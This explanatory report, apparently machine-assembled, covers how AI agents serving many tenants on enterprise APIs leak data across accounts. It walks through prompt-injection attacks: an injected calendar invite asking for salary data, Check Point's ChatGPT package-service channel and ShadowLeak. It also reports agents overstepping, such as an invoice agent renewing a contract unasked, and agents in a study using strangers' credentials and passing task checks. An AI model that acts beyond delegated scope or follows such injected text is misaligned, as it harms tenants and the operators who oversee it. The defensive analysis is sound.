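# Security and monitoring of AI agents acting for many users on enterprise APIs

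## How one company's interfaces come to serve agents acting for many users

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can look up an invoice, change an address or send a payment. It does this through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. Companies now connect agents to their payment, records and administrative APIs, and a single agent often works for many people at once.

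A service shared by many organisations has to keep these customers, called tenants, separate from one another, but an agent that works for all of them needs access to all their accounts. The danger is that the agent will read or change one tenant's data without permission while working for another, which is called a cross-account action. Some defences are designed to make such actions impossible, and others to limit the damage or detect the actions quickly.

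A survey by one vendor suggests that agents are already common in large firms. 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms in May and June 2026, and 46% of the developers among them ran agents in production, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*. 1Password sells password and access-management products, so it gains from concern about agent security. The figure does not separate agents that serve many users from those that serve one.

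### From an instruction to a changed record

For example, a company might sell booking software to 500 customers, most of them small clinics. Its support agent can read customer records, issue refunds and reset accounts. A bookkeeper at one clinic logs in to the support page, writes that the company charged the clinic twice in March, and asks for the second payment back.

The support application has checked her login, so it holds her identity and that of her clinic. It assembles a text for the language model from the company's standing instructions, her message, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model returns a structured request, in effect "look up this clinic's March invoices". The request has no effect outside the model until the application passes it to a connector, which turns it into a call to the billing API and attaches an access token, a credential that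 lets its holder call an API. A token usually has an expiry time and a scope, which lists the actions or data it permits. The billing API checks the token and returns the invoices. The application adds them to the model's text, and the model proposes a refund. This second request takes the same path, but it changes a payment record and moves money.

Companies can build the connector with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. In MCP terms, the support application is the host, the connector is a server, and the host runs a separate client for each server. The full conversation stays with the host. A server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. This protects the bookkeeper's privacy, but it also means the billing connector cannot compare a refund with the conversation that led to it.

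| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Her messages and the agent's replies | The tool calls, and the token behind them |
| Support application (host) | Her identity, her clinic, the whole conversation, each proposed call | Control over calls that reach the API by another route |
| Language model | Whatever text the application supplies | Proof of who wrote each part of that text |
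| Billing connector (MCP server) | The tool's name, its arguments, a token | The full conversation |
| Billing API | The token, the operation, the record | The reason for the call and, often, the person behind it |

No single row has everything needed for a sound decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the trade-off. A check close to the model has information about the task, but calls that take another route bypass it. A check at the API is much harder to bypass, but often the only information it has is the identity of the token's holder. How much information that identity provides depends on how the company has given the agent its authority.

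### Three ways for an agent to hold authority

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The company gives the agent one token for the billing API, good for all 500 customers. Every request reaches the API as coming from "support agent", whoever is typing, so customers are kept separate only if the agent, or the code around it, puts the right customer number into every call. Surapani and colleagues find this pattern in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud platform for running agents. Each agent there runs under a platform role, and every call traces back to that role, with no record of the human user. They find the same pattern in Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, though from documentation rather than audits of live systems. Tightening the role has limited benefit. They consider a role such as "support assistant" too coarse because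 the right permissions vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

Under impersonation, the agent presents a token that identifies the bookkeeper. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a published internet specification for trading one token for another, defines an impersonator as having all the user's rights within some defined context, where the receiving service cannot tell the two apart. The issuer can still limit the token's scope or lifetime, or restrict it to a single use. For the 500 clinics this is a large improvement, because the API holds the agent to the bookkeeper's own limits and she cannot open another clinic's invoices through it. But the log shows her name beside everything the agent did, so an investigator cannot separate her mistakes from the agent's. The agent also cannot issue refunds with her token, because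 the right to issue them belongs to the company and not to her, which gives the company a reason to fall back on the shared account.

With delegation, the agent acts under its own name as the bookkeeper's representative, and the token can name both. The billing API can then check whether this agent may issue refunds and whether the payment belongs to the clinic for which the agent is working. The specification by Jones and colleagues supports this, but leaves each deployment to decide whether the server that issues tokens includes both names and whether the billing API makes the second check. Newer proposals define the token formats in more detail.

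Official advice leans towards separate identities. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom tell developers to build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys. (A principal is the person, organisation or program in whose name a request is made.) That advice alone does not solve the clinics' problem, because a service account can have its own keys and still make requests that don't identify the customer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against shared and long-lived credentials, and its test for an access request includes both who is acting and on whose behalf.

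### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own wider permissions for someone who lacks them. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the idea an exact form. They represent permissions as a graph: a set R of pairs, where (x, y) means that x may access or influence y. An agent working for a logged-in user becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

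(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user isn't allowed to access the resource, but the agent is, and it carries out the request anyway. In their example, a user without access to the personnel database asks for all employees' salaries. The agent has access for administrative tasks and runs the query.

With a shared service account, the support agent is always one action away from this condition. For each of the 500 customers, there are 499 accounts that the agent can access but the customer cannot, or 249,500 pairings in all. Impersonation prevents this by limiting the agent to what the bookkeeper can access. Delegation leaves the agent's own access in place and relies on the API to check whether the bookkeeper may access the account.

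The condition's accuracy depends on the graph, however. If the company enters "the billing system" as one target, the agent counts as a confused deputy every time it issues a proper refund, because no customer may operate the billing system. The targets have to be individual accounts. Even then, a pair in R records only that one party may access or influence another, not what it may do, so a company would have to add the distinction between asking for a refund and ordering one.

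Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. In a scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they carry a trusted agent's name, so the attack is detected late. The scenario is invented, but the late detection follows directly from the service account, because a log that records only the agent doesn't show that the wrong person was directing it.

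### Prompt injection and honest error

Prompt injection could lead the agent to fetch another clinic's data even if the bookkeeper never asks for it. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or tool result that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. An old support ticket that the agent opens while looking into her double charge could contain such text. Help Net Security reports that 47% of developers in the 1Password survey had seen an agent do something they had not intended because it followed instructions hidden in outside material, such as an email or a web page.

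Outside text is often harmless and even necessary, so a definition of indirect prompt injection has to exclude such text. Siu and colleagues use the term when an instruction comes from a source the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. If a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's oven temperature meets only the first condition. An email that tells a summarising agent to send away all customer data meets both. The definition fits less well when an agent serves 500 customers. Read literally, it would not cover text from a second customer who is logged in at the same time, because that customer counts as authenticated. Under the framework, the action would still be insecure for a separate reason, which is that it does not serve the bookkeeper's task.

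Surapani and colleagues work through a hypothetical injection. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. A guard beside the model can block the email, but without extra information it cannot identify the invitation as the source of the request. A wrapper around the email tool can forbid outside recipients, but it cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. Only the coordinating application, if it records where each piece of text came from, can refuse for the right reason. A call that bypasses the application can be stopped only by a check at the service. Neither refusal depends on recognising the text as malicious, because the user delegated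 only reading the calendar, which does not cover sharing salaries or sending mail.

An agent can do the wrong thing without any attacker involved. It may pick the wrong one of two clinics with nearly the same name, or reset the logins when a bookkeeper who wrote "reset our account" meant the calendar settings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists misread intent as a common risk where tasks are ambiguous, and adds that models fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. One IT manager in the 1Password survey described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad. The resulting reports were inaccurate, and the staff took a while to find out why. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within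 the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the task of renewing the subscription, and doing so commits the company to a contract.

A confused deputy, a prompt injection and an error can all produce the same call to the billing API. A filter for suspicious text addresses only injection. An API rule that restricts each call to the bookkeeper's own clinic stops all three from reaching another clinic's account, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within her clinic's account, such as refunding the wrong invoice.

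### Payments, records and administration

The harm from such a mistake depends on the interface. On the payment interface, the support agent can refund the wrong clinic or the wrong amount, or repeat a correct refund until something stops it, such as a cap on the number of requests. OpenAI counts sending funds among the effects that may be difficult to contain or reverse. A mistaken refund to a known customer is probably easier to reverse than a payment to a stranger's account, because the company has a contract with the clinic and can bill it again.

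The support agent can read records or write to them. If it overwrites a clinic's address, the company can restore the old one, provided that it kept a copy and somebody notices the error. But if the agent shows one clinic another's patient bookings, the company can't undo the disclosure, even though the read changed nothing in the database. OpenAI makes the same point about disclosure. A "read-only" permission may therefore allow the least reversible harm that the agent can do.

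Actions taken through administrative interfaces can change who has access later. If an agent resets an account for the wrong person, that person may gain access to everything in it, including records and payment functions. The company can lock the account again within minutes, but it cannot undo what the intruder read or sent in the meantime. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar case in which a support agent handles tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without a proper review, and the agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up instead of having each request checked. An attacker who takes over the component can then invoke sensitive account-management functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

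The six agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out a support agent with refund and reset powers. OpenAI, which sells agents, is more permissive. It says companies can deploy them for such work if there is an independent check before actions like sending funds or changing records. The agencies and OpenAI disagree about how far such checks can be trusted.

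### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI offers three terms for discussing that question. An agent's reachable surface is all the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations to which it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible once the company's controls are in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can bring about before someone or something else has to make a separate decision.

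Under a shared service account, the booking company's agent can reach the records, refunds and resets of all 500 customers. If the company moves to delegation and the API refuses any call outside the clinic named in the token, the blast radius of a single conversation falls from 500 customers to one. If refunds above $200 and all resets also need staff approval, the largest refund the agent can complete alone is $200, although it could issue several unless the company also caps the total. Instructing the agent to stay within one account changes none of these figures, because nothing enforces the instruction.

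Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions does not fully protect sensitive data. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The person controls whether a reply is sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may have another permitted way to pass them on. A company therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

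Most of what companies report about their agents concerns which data the agents can access. In the 1Password survey, 71% of respondents said their agents could access sensitive information, and at about four in ten organisations agents had reached data they weren't approved to access, according to Help Net Security. Two firms that both report access to sensitive information may run very different risks if one's API checks every call against the customer and the other relies on the agent to pick the right account.

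## Asana in 2025 and ChatGPT in 2026: data crossing between accounts

More than 130,000 companies use Asana's project-management service. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers query their projects and tasks from AI products such as ChatGPT and Copilot. On 4 June Asana found that the server could show one company's data to users at another. The bug appears to date from the first release, according to the security firm UpGuard (2025), in which case it would have gone unnoticed for 34 days.

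According to Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025), the data at risk included task details, comments, project and team information, and uploaded files. Asana said no hacker had caused the problem, and UpGuard saw no indication that attackers had used the bug or that customers had viewed one another's data.

Asana took the server offline and fixed the code. On 16 June, twelve days after the discovery, it notified every customer with a user who had used the server. CCStartup's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) reports that Asana put the number of affected customers at about 1,000, less than 1% of the companies on the service. The server came back on 17 June. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) reports that Asana had reset every connection, so customers who wanted to use the server again had to reconnect by hand.

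In its notice, Asana attributed the fault to a bug in its code and did not explain further. It promised a post-mortem and offered logs to customers who asked for them. It did not publish a count of the records that had reached the wrong company. It also asked customers to review what they had retrieved and delete anything that was not theirs, so the data's owners had to trust other customers to delete it.

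### The cached-response explanation

Adversa AI, which sells AI security products, claims in *Asana AI Incident* that the data crossed between accounts because the server gave one organisation results it had cached for another, without rechecking which organisation was making the request. A cache stores the answer to a recent request so that the service can reuse it when the same request comes in again.

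At the booking company from the previous section, the support agent might ask for "March invoices" on behalf of one clinic, and the billing connector might store the answer under just those words. If a second clinic then asks for its March invoices, the connector finds a match and returns the first clinic's. The billing API never receives the second request, so even a perfect check there would not prevent the leak.

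Parts of Asana's notice fit this account, but the notice did not confirm it. Asana warned only customers who had used the server, and the data at risk was limited to what MCP users had permission to open. If the server had simply failed to check who owned a record, it could also have exposed data from companies that had never connected an AI product. But a server that confused two users' sessions would have produced the same pattern, so the cause remains uncertain.

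Adversa AI also criticises Asana for relying on users' tokens without giving the AI agent its own identity. That criticism is weaker because, if the cache was at fault, an agent with its own identity would still have received the wrong company's tasks.

### A shared package service inside ChatGPT

Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, found another way for data to cross between accounts. It discovered the fault in June 2026 and published its findings on 8 September, according to CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026).

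To run code for a user, ChatGPT starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. The containers had no direct internet access, and containers from different accounts could not contact one another. Because code often needs extra software packages, OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal package service. Willison (2026), a software developer, had seen the same arrangement in January, when ordinary outbound requests failed in his experiments but package installers worked through internal proxies.

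OpenAI had blocked the network paths between accounts, but containers from separate accounts used the same package service and could attach data to its items as well as download them. A container working for one account could then read what another account's container had written. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point compared this to a shared clipboard.

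An attacker could use the channel only if the victim's ChatGPT looked there for instructions. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to plant an instruction that would make it do so. The victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained one, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose) with the instruction hidden in its settings. The victim then had to send a message, which could be any ordinary question. The attacker could steal email only if the victim had also connected an email account.

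In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question, read data from the connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session, all in a single turn. A small "Talked to Gmail" label appeared with the answer, but Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) points out that it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the victim to stop the theft. The possible loss varied by session, because an attacker could reach only the files, conversation history and connected apps available in that session.

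OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the package service out of use, and the channel between accounts no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. ChatGPT can still be vulnerable to prompt injection, but the "Always ask" setting gives some protection by requiring the user's approval before a connected app performs an action.

In September 2025 the security firm Radware demonstrated an earlier attack, ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to a server the attacker controlled, according to eSecurity Planet. A provider can counter that kind of theft by restricting which outside addresses an agent may contact. That restriction would not have stopped Check Point's attack, because the data travelled from one account to the other inside OpenAI's own systems.

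### Taking the tenant from the token

To prevent such crossings, a company has to establish which tenant each call is for, and it should not rely on the model to do this. At the booking company, the login server can issue a signed token that names the bookkeeper and her clinic. The application attaches this token to each call the agent makes for her. The billing API verifies the signature and expiry time, then reads the clinic from the token. The model's tool description has no field for a clinic number, and if the model supplies one anyway, the API ignores it. Nothing typed into the conversation can alter the signed token, even if an injected instruction changes what the model writes.

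Some users belong to more than one tenant. If the bookkeeper does the accounts for two clinics, she should choose one at login or through a menu in the application, and the login server should then issue a token for that clinic alone. She should not be able to switch clinics by asking the agent, because an injected instruction could make the same request. A shared service account's token does not name a clinic, so a company that uses one has to replace it or add a separate, verified tenant identifier to each call.

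### Checking who owns each record

Knowing the caller's tenant is only half of the check, because the API must also find out who owns the record. Engineers call this object-level authorisation. For a call that touches a set of records, the API should proceed only if

action ∈ scope(token), and owner(r) = tenant(token) for every record r in the call.

The owner must come from the company's database. If it comes from the request, the model is again supplying the answer.

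Suppose the bookkeeper works for clinic 112 and means to ask the agent about invoice 7714, but types 7741, which belongs to clinic 305. Her login is genuine, her token has not expired, and its scope includes reading invoices. An API that checks only these things returns clinic 305's invoice. The agent has received a normal answer from a trusted tool, so it tells her what clinic 305 paid.

With object-level authorisation, the API looks for invoice 7741 only among clinic 112's invoices. It finds none and returns "not found", so the agent can suggest that she check the number. The API should give exactly the same reply for a number that no invoice has. If it replied "not allowed" for 7741 and "not found" for an unused number, a caller could try every number and learn which invoices exist.

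The check also stops a confused deputy or an injected instruction from reaching clinic 305's invoices. Long random invoice numbers would make an accidental match much less likely, but they can't replace the check, because people copy record numbers into emails, links and spreadsheets.

A single call can involve several records, and the API has to check all of them. A refund, for example, might name an invoice and a bank account to pay. If the API checks only the invoice, the agent could refund clinic 112's payment to clinic 305's bank account. For searches and totals, the database has to exclude records the user isn't allowed to access before it selects or adds up anything. Otherwise a user who asks "How much is overdue?" could get the sum for all 500 clinics, which discloses information about other customers' business even if no invoices are shown.

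The API also has to repeat the check on every call. A conversation may last an hour, and in that time the clinic may dismiss the bookkeeper or staff may move a record to another account. An agent that relies on permission decisions it stored at the start, like the support agent in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's hypothetical case, continues to act on them after they are out of date.

### Caches, storage and memory

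A cache needs its own protection because it can return an answer before the request reaches the ownership check. The usual remedy is to include the tenant in the cache key, the label under which the service stores each answer. The connector would then store the first clinic's answer under "clinic 112, March invoices". A request from clinic 305 would find no match and go on to the billing API.

A cache key that identifies only the tenant is often not enough. If the owner of clinic 112 asks for staff pay records, a receptionist at the same clinic should not receive the cached answer. The key therefore has to include the user, or the set of permissions under which the API produced the answer. The cache then saves less work, since 500 clinics asking the same question need 500 stored answers. The company can safely keep one shared copy of a public price list, but somebody should decide that for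 each type of data, with separate storage as the default.

The same applies wherever an agent leaves data that a later task might pick up, such as conversation memory, temporary files and search indexes built from customers' documents. The simplest arrangement is to give each tenant its own store and a credential that opens only that store. If tenants have to share a store, every entry needs an owner, and the system needs to check ownership on every read. A process that serves one clinic and then another should also start the second task with empty memory.

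A security team reviewing customer data might reasonably overlook a shared package service like the one in the ChatGPT case, because its purpose is to distribute software. The containers needed to download packages from the service, but they did not need to leave data there that other accounts could read. A service that every tenant uses should therefore be read-only for tenants' containers or keep each tenant's writes separate.

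A company also has to decide whether to separate only its users or also the tools each user opens. In an earlier version of ChatGPT, each user had their own container, but all the custom GPTs that the user opened shared it. One GPT could read or overwrite files that the user had given to another, according to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, until OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024. No data passed between users, but the GPT reading the files could have been written by a stranger. For the booking company, the equivalent would be an outside scheduling tool that can read files the bookkeeper uploaded for a refund.

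Platforms for building agents can have the same kind of fault, and companies that build on them inherit it. Check Point Research reports that Dify, an open-source AI platform, released version 1.14.2 to fix four vulnerabilities that could allow access without a login and expose one tenant's chats and uploaded files to other tenants.

### Testing with two tenants

A test with only one customer cannot reveal data crossing between customers. With a single clinic, every cached answer belongs to the clinic that requests it, so a cache whose keys omit the tenant passes every time. The vendor Adversa AI claims that Asana's testers missed the case of several organisations sending queries at once. That omission would explain how such a fault could go unnoticed until release.

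The booking company can create two test clinics, A and B, and give them different invoices. Testers first use A's token to request each of B's records through every tool, then swap the roles. Every attempt should return "not found". Testers should send these calls directly to the API, because a model might decline a request that the API would have allowed, which would hide the missing check.

Next, both clinics ask the same question, first one after the other and then at the same moment. A faulty cache gives the wrong answer only to the clinic that asks second, and only while the first answer is still stored. Sending the requests at the same moment can also reveal a server that confuses two sessions. Testers should repeat the test after each change to the connector or its cache.

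To test for shared storage, a task running for A writes a distinctive string in every place it can reach, and a task running for B searches for it. This would have revealed the channel in ChatGPT if the testers had included the data attached to packages. The test misses any place that isn't on the list, so it is safer to build the list from what a container can write to than from a diagram of where customer data should be.

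### Planted records and mismatch alerts

Tests cover the situations that somebody has thought of, so a company also needs a way to notice leaks in the running service. Users may report leaks, but these reports can be hard to interpret. According to the report *URGENT*, Adam Uzonyi, an independent security researcher, was using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes when he received detailed information that had not come from his account or uploads. The vendor's bug-bounty programme rated the finding critical and paid $2,000. The report suggests shared infrastructure as a possible cause but does not establish one. A language model can also invent a convincing record, so a stranger's name and address in a reply do not prove that data has leaked.

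The company can remove that doubt by planting a marker record, an invoice containing a long random string, in a test clinic's account. It then scans everything the service sends to other clinics for that string. A model could not plausibly invent the string, so a single appearance means that data has crossed, whether the fault is in a cache, a search index or the agent's memory. The scan should cover tool results as well as final replies, because the model may leave the string out when it summarises an invoice.

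Markers detect only leaks that include them. If the company adds five test clinics to its 500 customers, and a leak is equally likely to expose any account, one leak has about a 1% chance of exposing a test clinic. After 100 independent leaks, the chance that at least one has exposed a test clinic is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The test clinics must also make regular requests, since a cache holds nothing from an account that nobody uses.

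An alert on tenant mismatch can catch the first leak. For each call, the service logs the caller's tenant from the token and the owner of every record in the answer, and it raises an alert if any owner differs from the caller's tenant. The service has to compare them just before the answer leaves the connector, and cached answers must carry their owner's label, or the alert will miss the leak that Adversa AI describes. The same log would let the company tell each customer which records had gone to whom.

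Refused requests need different treatment. When the bookkeeper mistypes her invoice number, the API finds nothing under her clinic, and a separate check can record that invoice 7741 belongs to clinic 305. One such entry probably means a typing error. Several from one conversation suggest that someone is trying numbers or that an injected instruction is directing the agent. Even one record that reaches the wrong tenant calls for an investigation.

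In Check Point's demonstration, a mismatch alert on Gmail would not have fired. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, ChatGPT reaches connected apps through permissions granted under OAuth, a standard way for users to let one service act for them on another. Gmail therefore received a request for the victim's mail made with the victim's own permission. The mismatch occurred at the package service, where one account read what another had written, so only an alert there could have caught it.

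Alerts on unusual numbers of requests would miss most of these leaks. If each of the 500 clinics generates 40 calls a day, the billing API receives 20,000, and the bookkeeper's request for invoice 7741 is one of them. An alert set at three times a clinic's normal traffic would fire only at 120 calls, and one sensitive enough to catch a single extra call would fire constantly. A leak from the cache is even less visible at the API, because the request that receives the wrong invoice never reaches it.

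## Tests of whether agents keep customers' records apart

If an API doesn't check who owns each record, only the model's judgement keeps customers' records apart. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how reliable that judgement is.

### Salesforce's test in 2025

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Salesforce's research division, tested agents built on nine models by giving them access to Salesforce systems containing invented customer records. Of its 4,280 queries, 3,800 are ordinary business tasks. The other 480 ask for something the agent should withhold, such as another customer's phone number or orders, internal performance figures, or confidential company rules. GPT-4o graded the replies, and an agent passed if it refused or showed that it recognised the information as confidential.

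The researchers published confidentiality scores for only one of their two simulated companies, which accounts for 240 of these queries. With standard instructions and a single exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, refusing five of the 240 queries (2.1%), while four of the nine models refused none.

The researchers then explicitly told the agents to decline requests for sensitive information. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from zero to 34.2%, while its completion rate on two customer-facing tasks fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, and its task completion fell by 5.7 percentage points. GPT-4o mini refused most often, at 62.9%, and its task completion did not fall, but it had completed only 8.5% before the instruction. Its refusal rate dropped to 47.9% in longer conversations.

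These models are now several generations old. The test also counted refusals rather than disclosures, so an agent failed whether it disclosed a customer's phone number or looked for it and couldn't find it. Because the agents had general query tools for the database, the scores don't measure what a stricter API would have blocked.

### A refused cancellation and a completed lookup

A much smaller test covered the API as well as the model. According to *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At*, an August 2026 post by the software firm Pixelworx, a developer built a mock online shop and gave an agent tools to look up and cancel orders. He asked the agent to cancel a stranger's order and, in a separate request, to look one up. He tried three models, each with and without a check on who owned the order.

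Without the check, the most advanced model refused every cancellation but completed every lookup. The link to the developer's write-up gives the count for Claude Sonnet 5 as 100 lookups out of 100. With the check, none of the models disclosed a stranger's order, and customers could still ask about their own. This is one developer's account of his own test in one mock shop, so it can't show how often agents in real shops behave this way.

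The test illustrates three questions that a single score can mix up: whether the model refuses to make the call, whether the API refuses the call if the model makes it, and whether the agent had already read the data before the model or the API refused.

At the booking company, for example, a bookkeeper at clinic 112 might ask the agent to cancel a booking that belongs to clinic 305. The agent looks up the booking, sees that it belongs to another clinic, and declines. But the API has already returned a patient's name and appointment time, and both remain in the conversation, where a later question could lead the agent to reveal them. A tester who reads only the reply would miss this and record a success. To answer all three questions, the tester needs a log of each call the model proposed, what the API returned, and who owned the records.

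Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that tests should cover both what an agent did and what unauthorised effects remained possible. By that standard, the unguarded shop also fails on cancellations. The model refused them all, but the tool would still have cancelled another customer's order if a differently worded request had led the model to call it.

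### Current models as gatekeepers

Newer models are much better at refusing unauthorized requests when they know who may see what. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on several multi-user tasks in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In one task, the model guards a resource such as a salary database and receives requests from several people, only some of whom may see it. Some of the people without permission falsely claim to have it or try to trick the model through role-play. The model gets a privacy score for withholding information from people who lack permission and a utility score for helping those who have it, each out of 100.

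GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9. A support agent with Sol's scores would almost never leak a record but would often fail to help customers who asked for their own records.

Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a one-question test would have made it look much safer than it was.

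A company can add a filter after the model. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes one that searches every outgoing reply for restricted values and replaces any it finds with a refusal. Such a filter can stop an exact salary from reaching the wrong person, but a reply that says "just under sixty thousand" would probably get through. The filter also acts only after the model has received the data.

### Another user's password in memory

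Agents that remember earlier conversations have another way into the wrong account. A note that the agent saved while serving one customer may contain a password, and the agent may retrieve that note while serving someone else. This was the subject of a study by So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, who used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They separated three events: another user's credential reaches the model (E), the agent acts with it (B), and the other user's account changes (S). The chance of a changed account is then

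Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B].

The formula leaves out the harm from reading someone's mail, because reading changes nothing in the account.

When the researchers pooled 763 logins in one memory, the agent retrieved another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps its tasks required, but it rarely used those credentials. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in three of 60 with another. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs.

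To find out when agents use the wrong login, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with someone else's. They ran 35 tasks on each of seven models and varied only how the memory described the login. The table shows the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

| Model | Listed as the user's record | Same, with owner's name at the end | Note from an earlier session, no name | Same note, owner named |
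|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

In the first column, the agents also changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs per model. The researchers concede that an agent is arguably following instructions when it uses a login listed as its user's own, and they do not present these figures as an estimate of how often misuse happens in practice.

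Naming the owner in the note almost eliminated misuse, which fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs across these tasks and an earlier set. It also helped agents complete more tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 15 of 35 tasks with named notes and 9 without names, while GPT-5.4 completed 19 with names and 10 without. But when the memory held only the user's own credentials, the three models tested this way completed three to five fewer tasks out of 35 than they did with no memory.

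When the researchers told agents to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the person asking, Claude Sonnet 5's misuse fell only from 31 runs to 25. This general rule worked less well than naming the credential's owner in the notes. But when the notes wrongly named the person asking as the owner of somebody else's credential, DeepSeek used it in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. The company therefore has to take the owner's name from a verified login when it saves the note.

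Checking only whether an agent completed its task can miss this kind of failure. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's check while using another person's account. In one of these runs, DeepSeek had to buy a pair of earbuds. It paid with a stranger's saved card, had them sent to the stranger's address, and passed all nine tests.

The danger appears smaller where a service authenticates the customer before the agent can act. In a simulated retail service of this kind, So and colleagues also ran DeepSeek on 115 tasks. The agent's memory returned another customer's record in 86 of them, but the agent accessed another customer's data in only one, the same number as with no memory.

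A company can also keep the wrong notes from reaching the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with invented users in which any one of three measures blocked the leak: a separate store for each user, a search filtered by owner, or an ownership check on the notes that the search returned. But filtering by owner can leave an agent with few notes to use. When So and colleagues used a language model to identify each note's owner and discarded other users' notes, misuse fell from 35 of 60 runs to none, but the memory was empty for at least 44 of the 60 tasks.

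### One customer's habits in another's answers

An agent's memory of one user can affect another even if it contains no passwords or customer records. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent learns one person's way of working and applies it to everyone. They wrote 34 harmless conventions, such as treating "last year" as the past twelve months, paired each with up to three later tasks that it might spoil, and ran every pair three times. A run counted as a failure if the convention changed the later user's result.

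The failure rate was 60% on one hospital database, 71% on another and 57% in a simulated Slack workspace. The researchers picked tasks that were related to the conventions and that the agent got right without them, so these rates are much higher than a company should expect across all its sessions. They may also not hold for current models, because the researchers tested only GPT-4o, which is now old.

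This type of error could get past every check described so far. Suppose one clinic tells the booking company's agent to count an invoice as overdue only after 60 days, and the agent remembers this as a general rule. A second clinic then asks how many of its invoices are overdue and gets a number that is too low. Every invoice in the count belongs to the second clinic, so the API is right to return them and no mismatch alert fires. The clinic may not notice the error either. On the second hospital database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

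The researchers tried rewriting each conversation before the agent stored it, to remove personal conventions and keep the facts. If the rewriter could not separate the two, it stored nothing, which protects later users but leaves less information in the agent's memory. Failures fell to 6% in the Slack workspace but only to 41% and 33% on the hospital databases. The memory there also held code from earlier answers, which still applied the convention after the rewriter had removed it from the text. Giving each clinic a separate memory would prevent conventions from spreading between clinics, but colleagues at the same clinic could still affect each other's answers.

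### A 1% failure rate at 100,000 sessions a day

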